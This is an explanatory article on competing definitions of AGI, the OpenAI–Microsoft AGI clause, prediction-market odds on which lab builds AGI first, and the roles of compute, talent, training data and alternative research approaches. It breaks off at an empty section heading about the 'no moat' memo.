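# Which organization will build the first AGI, and does coming first matter?

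## What counts as AGI and who decides that it has been reached

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and some already talk more about superintelligence. Most of these companies are frontier labs, organizations whose best models are among the most capable in the world.

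OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory under Demis Hassabis, makes Gemini. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models. The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Many of their models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. A government might also start its own project.

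The term AGI is older than most of these companies. A small group of researchers worked under that name during the "AI winter" of the 1990s, according to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. One of them, Ben Goertzel, expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, and regards that level as an arbitrary point. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view AGI arrived years ago, as he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn what current models know.

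### Four finish lines

The most quoted definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This isn't limited to desk jobs, so on a strict reading it includes nursing and plumbing. OpenAI has since introduced a test of economic usefulness, based on real tasks from 44 occupations, in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, the company has also defined AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, which is a much easier standard to meet.

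A second threshold for AGI is financial. Under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would reach AGI once it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. The agreement is secret, and the figure comes from a press report.

Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system given only the knowledge physicists had before 1905 can arrive at the results Albert Einstein published that year: special relativity, an explanation of the photoelectric effect and an account of why small particles jiggle in water. Nearly every human would fail this test, so a system could equal ordinary professionals in every trade and still not count as AGI by Hassabis's standard.

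The fourth comes from Metaculus, a website that scores the accuracy of people's forecasts of future events. Its main AGI question has detailed resolution criteria, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, also uses. A single unified software system must meet them all. It must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to expose the machine exchange text, images and audio with it. It must also average 90% on a broad set of academic questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Finally, given suitable robotic hardware and ordinary written instructions, it must assemble a detailed scale model of a Ferrari racing car or an equivalent.

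The definition of AGI affects which organization is likely to reach it first. The Charter's wording favors the lab with the best office-work agents, and a profit test favors the one with the most paying customers. The Einstein test suits Hassabis's laboratory, which has long applied its systems to scientific problems. The model car test would favor a company that also works on robots.

### The clause that put a price on the word

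For about seven years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from that point. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once AGI arrived, and the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would end its largest backer's rights to its best technology. Microsoft had a strong reason to dispute any such declaration, and the Charter's definition was vague enough to let it.

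The 2023 agreement replaced the phrase with a profit threshold, The Information reported in December 2024. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, or about $100 billion. An impressive demonstration would no longer be enough. Microsoft also had less to fear from a declaration of AGI, because by then its full payout would at least be foreseeable. But the threshold depended on the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI could have declared AGI based on a projection, and Microsoft could have insisted on seeing actual profits first.

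In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept exclusive rights until AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's verification or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI still stood to gain if the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft if it did not, but neither company could now decide the question alone. Because the research rights would expire after 2030 anyway, OpenAI would also gain a little less from an early declaration with each year that passed. In February 2026 the companies said they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for declaring it.

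Two months later they dropped the arrangement. Under the amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a license through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to read any other way. Neither company can now change the revenue share payments by declaring or denying that AGI has been reached.

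In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. The clause is good evidence for that. Its threshold moved from work to profit to the verdict of a panel, and each change came from negotiation rather than a new finding about intelligence. They also argue that the term refers to no particular imminent technology. The history of one contract can't establish that, since people can negotiate the definition of something real.

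### What Brockman claimed

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that operates ordinary software through the screen, much as a person does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", and most headlines repeated the phrase.

The rest of the briefing was more cautious. Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said only "I think it might be about this model" on whether Astra marked AGI's arrival. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, adds that Brockman had once expected a single big moment but now thought AGI had come in bits and pieces.

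When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes the exchange from The New Stack. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI lost nothing by using it as one. That seems right, and it makes the statement weaker evidence. Until April, OpenAI would have had to go before a panel of experts if it declared AGI, but by September nobody had to check such a claim.

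Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been playing down the term AGI for some time. In the summer of 2025 he told CNBC that it was "not a super-useful term", Fortune (2025) reported. On the Big Technology Podcast, he suggested that AGI might already have gone by unnoticed and said of the term that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central, although the Charter's definition had been on OpenAI's website for years.

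### Astra against the four tests

| Test | What would settle it | Who judges | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Nobody in particular | Fails on the evidence so far |
| $100 billion profit | Systems able to earn that much | OpenAI and Microsoft, under a term they have since dropped | Cannot be decided |
| Einstein test | The 1905 results, from earlier knowledge alone | Physicists, presumably | Cannot be decided |
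| Metaculus question | One system that meets every criterion | Metaculus | Has not passed |

Astra passes none of the four. GDPval would be the obvious evidence for the Charter test, which OpenAI set for itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* does give other work-related scores: 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%. These are large gains, but the company gave no human scores beside them, so they don't show that Astra can "outperform humans," as the Charter requires.

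The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra did better than Sol on long knowledge-work tasks but worse, by a similar margin, on an economically weighted benchmark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The Remote Labor Index does compare AI with people, using 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields that took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with one made by a paid professional. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the headline figure is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. In July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 16.1%, The Decoder reported. Astra came out later and beats Fable 5 on AutomationBench by 41.4% to 17.4%, so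 it would probably do better here too. But it would have to more than triple Fable 5's rate to reach half of the projects, and the index leaves out all physical work. Still, the top rate was 2.5% only eight months earlier, so this verdict could quickly go out of date.

The profit test is undecidable because it depends on what a system could earn, which nobody can observe in advance. If OpenAI does one day earn $100 billion in profit, several generations of models will have contributed, and identifying which one met the test will be guesswork.

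Astra cannot be given the Einstein test, because its training data includes modern physics. The nearest evidence is in mathematics. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that bound to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. These are real discoveries, but they answer questions that mathematicians had already posed, whereas special relativity replaced the ideas of space and time that physicists had used to pose their questions. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it still lacks a creative spark.

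A fair trial would need a new model trained only on writing from before 1905. That is much less text than the internet contains, so Bach's complaint about how much data current systems need applies here. If such a model failed, the reason might be a lack of ability or only a lack of training data.

The academic and programming criteria in the Metaculus question now look like the easy ones. But OpenAI reported no two-hour adversarial Turing test for Astra and no robot building a model car. The question was still open at least two months after Astra's launch, and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed an estimate of April 15, 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters.

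Brockman's best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games separate from these four tests. The games, made by the ARC Prize foundation, come with no instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. That is close to the foundation's definition of AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The foundation still declined to call Astra AGI, arguing that the games are closed and rule-bound in a way that the world is not.

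The 99.9% run also used OpenAI's own harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools. Astra scored 62.7% with the plain harness that ARC Prize offers to every developer. Sol had scored 7.8% with that same harness, so the improvement is very large even without OpenAI's software.

If Astra is AGI because of its general ability, it is difficult to say why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 are not, which is a problem for anyone who wants to call OpenAI first. Both scored higher than Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index at the time of the launch. Astra scored 61, level with Sol, and Claude Fable 5.1 was about five points ahead. No single index settles which model is best, and Artificial Analysis replaced this one with a harder version the day after the launch.

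### What to fix before comparing forecasts

A bet that OpenAI's leaders would say AGI had arrived could reasonably have paid out in September 2026. Metaculus forecasters expect AGI, as their question defines it, in 2030, more than three years later. Both dates can be right because they rest on different criteria.

A forecast about the first AGI needs a threshold defined precisely enough that two people would agree on whether a given system meets it. It also needs a named judge, because a forecast that depends on a company's own announcement is partly a forecast about its publicity. Finally, it needs to specify whether the system is a bare model or a model with the best harness anyone can build for it, a choice that made a 37-point difference on ARC-AGI-3.

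Forecasters also need to specify when AGI counts as reached. Metaculus requires a system that someone has "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so a lab that kept its AGI secret for a year could lose first place to a rival that built one later but announced it sooner. Odds on which lab will be first may or may not assume that somebody succeeds before a deadline, so the meaning of a 30% chance for one company depends on whether "nobody by 2030" was among the possible answers.

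## Which organization forecasters and the labs expect to be first

In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus favored Alphabet, Google's parent company, while traders in one market on Manifold, where people bet with play money, favored OpenAI. The two questions have different deadlines. Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) can stay open until the end of 2075, while Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* closes at the end of 2029. If no system has qualified by then, the Manifold market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. A Manifold trader who expects AGI in 2035 should therefore bet on the likely leader in 2029, which may not be the company that eventually builds AGI first.

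| Reading | Alphabet (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, April 2025 | 20% | 31% | 16% |
| Manifold, November 2025 | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| Metaculus, 2025 (61 forecasters) | 34.6% | 21.2% | 18.2% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 (61 forecasters) | 35.2% | 21.5% | 17.7% |
| Metaculus, June 2026 (78 forecasters) | 33.1% | 21.6% | 26.4% |

Anthropic gained almost nine percentage points on Metaculus between November and June and passed OpenAI. Most of that gain came from candidates outside the top three, whose combined share fell from about 26% to 19%. The June reading predates GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models, so it doesn't reflect any effect they had on forecasts.

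OpenAI's lead on Manifold also depended on the market. Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favorite in two others.

### How much the odds can tell

These odds come from so few people that a handful of confident ones can move them by several points. The Metaculus question on who will build AGI had only 98 forecasters at a later count in 2026, a small fraction of the number who have forecast when AGI will arrive. The Manifold market had about 60 traders in November 2025.

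Traders also have little reason to correct a small error. Suppose a trader in November 2025 thought Anthropic's chance was 15% when the market price implied 12%. By buying at that price, the trader could expect a gain of 25%, but only after four years, which is under 6% a year. The trader could earn more by putting the same play money into markets that close the next month.

Some prediction markets settle solely on what a company announces. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a market on the exchange Kalshi that requires a company to announce officially that it has achieved AGI. A claim of "AGI-level" does not count. Traders there put the chance of such an announcement before 2029 at 64%. Brockman's remarks at the Astra launch show how much the outcome could depend on the wording of one sentence.

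Other markets depend on a single judge. In *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, the creator promised to decide the winner by subjectively judging the models they could use. In April 2025 traders gave OpenAI a 32% chance, Google 17% and Anthropic 14%. Even a careful judge would have struggled to choose that December, because the rankings disagreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the best-known public leaderboard, while Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro ahead by 154.7 to 153.4, well within the margin of error.

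### Forecasts that have already come due

Nobody can score a forecast about the first AGI yet, but crowds have also predicted which company would top Arena (formerly LMArena), a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

In August 2025, traders in *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025) gave Google a 44% chance of leading at the end of the year and OpenAI 26%, and Google did lead. In January 2026, forecasters in Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) gave Google a 41% chance of ranking first on November 13, 2026, OpenAI 20%, xAI 14% and Anthropic 13%. Google led again, with Gemini 4 Carbon first and another Gemini model second in the rankings for the week of November 9 to 15, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

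The February 2026 forecast is more impressive. When Good Judgment Open asked who would lead Arena on May 29, Google was first, yet first-day forecasters preferred Anthropic, by 34% to 29.5%. DataLearner's *Text Generation Arena 文本生成模型排行榜* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first in the rankings for May 28.

The favorite won all three times. If the odds of 44%, 41% and 34% had been exactly right and the results independent, that would happen only about 6% of the time. Either the forecasters were lucky or they were too cautious, and three questions are too few to tell which.

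The November success depended a good deal on the date, since the crowd's favorite would have lost to its fourth choice if the question had closed on September 13 instead of November 13. Anthropic held Arena's top five places in July, according to *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King* (Elmarhar, 2026), and its Claude Fable 5 was still first in early September. Claude Opus 5.5 took the top spot on September 27, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later, according to *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026).

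Forecasts from the last few days before a deadline are a much weaker test. Good Judgment Open's crowd ended at 93% for Google on the November 2025 version of the question, but Google was already leading by then. OpenAI had been first when that question opened in December 2024.

Arena also measures which answers people like, which is different from measuring how close a model is to AGI. In late November 2026, Gemini models held the top three places in its text ranking, but Claude Fable 5.2 led a separate ranking of agents at work, with the best Gemini model second. Success at predicting Arena's rankings is therefore only modest evidence that the same crowds can predict who will build AGI first.

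### Why the arrival date changes the odds

A lab's chance of being first depends on when AGI comes. For each possible period, multiply the chance that AGI arrives then by the lab's chance of being first if it does, and add up the results:

P(lab is first) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period t) × P(lab is first, given arrival in period t)

The numbers in this example are invented. Two forecasters agree that today's leader has a strong position for the next two years and a weaker one later, and that a newcomer (a lab not yet at the frontier) needs time to catch up. They disagree only about when the first AGI will be built.

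| Arrival of AGI | Today's leader is first | A newcomer is first | Early forecaster's odds on the date | Late forecaster's odds on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 50% | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| After 2032 | 15% | 40% | 10% | 60% |

For the early forecaster, the leader's chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 15%, or 40.5%. For the late forecaster, it is 23%. The newcomer's chance rises from 9.7% for the early forecaster to 28.7% for the late one, who therefore gives the newcomer a better chance than today's leader. Disagreement about which lab is ahead can therefore come from disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

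The date of the first AGI is very uncertain. In one 2026 reading, the main Metaculus question had a median of November 2030, but with a 25% chance of a date after October 2036. The median had been 2033 in February, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave "Other" a 10.5% chance, which looks low with so much time left. Anthropic, a leading lab, is only five years old, and on another question the forecasters gave about even odds that at least two new labs would become leading labs before 2030, each within two years of its founding.

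### How the favorite changed

For most of the 2010s DeepMind was the obvious candidate. Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 to build general intelligence, when few companies would admit to having that goal. Google bought it in 2014. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Many experts had expected that to take another decade.

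By then Google's strength had already led others to found a rival. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. That December they and several others founded OpenAI. The email came out in later litigation between Altman and Musk.

OpenAI remained the challenger until it released ChatGPT in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year. No model since has held first place for much more than three months. In November 2023, one commenter on the Manifold market about the end of 2025 said they would have named OpenAI "hands down" a week earlier, but had switched to Microsoft because OpenAI's board had just fired Altman and Microsoft had offered him a job. Altman was back at OpenAI within days. Another commenter that month dismissed Meta and Google as "late to the game".

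Google recovered in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Arena in early November, and Gemini 3 Pro replaced it on November 18. The new model ranked first of the 147 that Epoch AI was tracking, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported that the model also led Arena's text, web development and vision rankings.

The caution in that title was sensible. Anthropic reached the top of Arena with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Fable 5, released in June. This is the most likely reason for its rise on Metaculus, although forecasters there never put it ahead of Alphabet. Its lead also depended on the measure, since Epoch AI's index scored Fable 5 at 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3.

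In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its odds of reaching the state of the art again had fallen to zero. Less than two months later, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on Arena. Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that by early November Google also led Artificial Analysis's index, with 60 points to 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. These results make the Metaculus forecasters who had kept Alphabet as favorite in June look wiser, but a one-point lead doesn't prove they were right about AGI.

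### Google's ambition and Musk's deadlines

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's technology chief, took over the day-to-day running of the laboratory from Hassabis, who became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes two accounts of the change. Google and Hassabis say he chose to return to science, while the other account points to a struggle over control. Several prominent researchers left that summer, including Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer.

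In November Kavukcuoglu said that reaching AGI first was still the laboratory's "North Star", and that Google had always stayed focused on the frontier. He also conceded that nobody has settled exactly what AGI is. 财联社's *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026) reports the interview.

The recent record partly supports Kavukcuoglu. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about 50 days, after falling well behind Anthropic and OpenAI. He attributes the recovery partly to AI systems that help improve AI, and partly to decisions made six or seven months earlier. Those decisions came before the August reshuffle, so they owe little to the new structure. But Kavukcuoglu already oversaw Gemini before the reshuffle, which makes his account of continuity more believable. He gave no date for AGI, so his ambition isn't a prediction that anyone can prove wrong.

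In late 2024 Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and he said he was "100%" sure that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the first prediction as missed. Four of the five forecasts that the site had settled by August 2026 were misses, including Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

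On November 10, 2026, Musk admitted that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, International Business Times UK reported. That gives him until about February 10, 2027. His record is a reason to doubt that he will meet that date, and even if he does, xAI will only have passed a model that Anthropic released in September.

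Traders had been optimistic about xAI too. On a Solflare listing that appears to date from January 2026, they gave Grok a 24% chance of being the best AI at the end of the year, second only to Gemini. That estimate now looks too high, given Musk's own admission.

### A government project

These forecasts assume that a company will build the first AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that the US government would step in. He forecast that officials would grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and start considering whether they needed an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. He expected the project to be under way by 2028, with a few hundred core researchers working at a secure site.

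That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. An essay in Lawfare accepted the goal of American leadership but argued that the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. It proposed the Apollo program instead, as a template for a broader national effort.

Epoch AI gives three features of such a project: the government starts it, it brings together private AI resources such as computing power, and its spending reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programs at their peak. The US government's best-known steps since then fall well short of this. Stargate, which President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025, is a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend private money on data centers. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by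 executive order that November, is a government program, and the order compares it to the Manhattan Project. But it is meant to speed up science with federal data and supercomputers, and it leaves the frontier labs in private hands.

Forecasters have not become more confident in Aschenbrenner's scenario. On Manifold, the odds in *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?* fell from 40% in December 2024 to 35% a month later. On Metaculus, the median launch date in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027 as of October 2025 and February 2028 in a 2026 reading.

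The same forecasters expect AGI to come after even that later date, yet they give a government project only an 11% chance of building it first, about the same as the 10% in October 2024. They give a for-profit corporation 87%. Traders in the Manifold market on who will be first gave a government a 9% chance in both April and November 2025.

These numbers are compatible, because it is easier for a government to launch an AGI project than to build AGI first. It would need to recruit researchers and gather computing power while the companies kept improving their own models. Taking over an existing lab would give it a much better chance, but would face considerable political and legal obstacles.

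A government could also pay a company to do the work, as the US government did with much of Apollo. Under Manifold's rules, the company would count as the winner if it did most of the work, even with government funding. The 9% is therefore the estimated chance that a government laboratory will build the first AGI, and the chance that a government will control it could be a good deal higher.

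## What puts a lab ahead and whether a lead lasts

Any organization that hopes to build the first AGI, including a government laboratory, needs compute (the processing power for training and running AI models), talented researchers and data.

### Compute

Compute is the input most likely to decide which lab leads. Labs use most of their compute for experiments, so a lab with more of it can test more ideas as well as train bigger models. Some ideas also help more at larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't catch up by inventing better methods, copying theirs or training on their models' outputs.

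The table shows each lab's estimated compute, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, and its best score on Epoch AI's index by late May 2026. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | Compute, December 2025 | 90% range | Best index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 156.6 |
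| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 155.1 |

The two rankings match exactly, but the ranges overlap so much that the match could be due to chance. xAI ranked fifth on compute with about 615,000, which is consistent with Musk's admission about Grok 4.8.

By October, the labs' model scores no longer matched their compute. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had been catching up on compute. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

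Good models also bring in the money for more compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, nearly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI, which had no leading model, chose to rent these chips to a rival.

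A parent company's spending is a poor guide to its lab's compute. Cailian Press (财联社) puts Alphabet's planned AI spending for 2026 at up to $205 billion, compared with Meta's $130 billion to $145 billion. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents much of it to other companies, and DeepMind shares the rest with products such as recommendation systems. Google owned the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used well under half of that compute.

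Compute doesn't determine which lab is ahead when the labs have amounts within a factor of three of one another, but it may still determine which labs can compete at all. *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)* counted only five companies that were pursuing AGI and had frontier training compute, the four in the table and xAI. A leading training system cost $5 billion to $7 billion in 2024 and $7 billion to $11 billion a year later, which few newcomers can afford.

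### Talent

Meta has run the most expensive test of whether a company can reach the frontier by hiring. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI for advice. Wang replied that Meta needed a small number of exceptional people, according to Witman's *A 44-minute call and a memo* (2026). *Life After Llama* recounts that in June Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion, made Wang its chief AI officer and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

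The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) found that it trailed the open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks, but Epoch AI's index puts it above Kimi K2.6, by 155.1 to 151.6. Fortune (2026) reported that in July version 1.1 still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models on a coding leaderboard. By September, version 1.3 had passed Astra on Artificial Analysis's index.

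Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model it calls frontier-class, in October, fourteen months after the overhaul began, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026). Eleven days later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked above Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

Meta recovered quickly, in a little over a year, but the hires may not be the only reason. Meta also nearly doubled its capital spending, from $72.2 billion in 2025, and trained Muse Wonder in a gigawatt-scale data center. It attributes part of the improvement to a larger base model, which takes more compute.

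Google lost senior researchers while Meta was gaining them. In August 2026 Gemini's two original technical co-leads left to found a startup. By then Google had delayed its next flagship model by two months because it lagged in areas such as coding, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). Google had regained first place on Arena by October, which might suggest the departures did little harm.

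That conclusion is premature, because Kavukcuoglu credits the recovery to decisions made while those researchers were still at Google. If he is right, the harm from losing them may not show until 2027.

### Data

Public text gives no lab much of an advantage, since all of them can collect it. User data is less evenly spread, because Google, Meta and OpenAI serve huge numbers of people, whose requests show what they want and where a model fails. But Anthropic has led several rankings with a much smaller consumer audience, so user data hasn't been decisive.

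The scarce data now consists of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a whole job and earns a reward if the result passes a check. Someone has to write each task, build a software environment for it and devise the check. The model learns nothing if the task is too easy or so hard that the model never earns a reward.

Writing these tasks is expensive. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a company that makes them, pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects about one good task a week from each. They consider Anthropic's heavy purchases of coding tasks an important reason Claude is good at programming. Meta has assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks, and it records employees' screens and keystrokes as a source of realistic ones.

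Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much reinforcement learning can add to an existing model. Instead of building a new base model, Moonshot took Kimi K3, released in July, and trained it further with far more reinforcement learning. Its score on Artificial Analysis's index rose by 11 points, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other command-line work, rose from 13% to 65.7%, according to 新智元's *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*. The gain took about three months, which suggests that rivals can also catch up quickly on this input. Much of it is for sale, so a lab that relies on it can lose its advantage to anyone willing to pay.

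### LeCun's dissent

All three inputs matter less if large language models are the wrong route to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and founded Meta's AI research laboratory, has argued for years that they are. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which pursues a different approach.

One of his arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each step has a probability e of going irretrievably wrong, the probability that an answer of n steps stays correct is

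P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model can't repair its errors, an error rate of 1% per step means that a 100-step answer is correct only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step answer almost never is. The assumption that errors can't be repaired is the weak point of this argument. A model that notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%, and it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time. Current models do check their work and go back to fix mistakes, which helps explain how they complete long programming tasks.

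LeCun also argues that text captures only a small part of the world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest language models take in from text, and the child understands how objects behave. He wants systems to learn a "world model", an internal simulation they can use to predict what an action will do before they take it. His design predicts an abstract summary of what happens next and ignores unpredictable details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree.

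The evidence from 2026 mostly goes against LeCun. Astra had a near-perfect run on ARC-AGI-3, which required it to work out unfamiliar games, though it used OpenAI's own harness. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best AI score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. The test measures something close to the physical understanding that LeCun expects these models to lack, but it uses photographs, which are easier to interpret than furniture is to build.

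The market in training tasks gives LeCun some support, because a person can learn a new office job without thousands of graded exercises. But Meta reports that Muse Wonder Full does better on tasks it wasn't trained for than one would expect from the earlier Muse Spark 1.3. His objection therefore looks weak if AGI is defined by office work, and stronger if it is defined by the Metaculus question, which includes assembling a model car.

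If LeCun is right, AGI will probably come later and today's rankings will be less useful for predicting who builds it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organization outside today's leading group has a 40% chance of being first if he is right and 5% if he is wrong. A forecaster who gives LeCun a 10% chance of being right should then give outsiders an 8.5% chance of being first, and one who gives him a 50% chance should give them 22.5%. The large labs would have an advantage even if he is right, because they could use their chips and researchers to develop a new method, and Google DeepMind already builds world models.

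### The "no moat" memo

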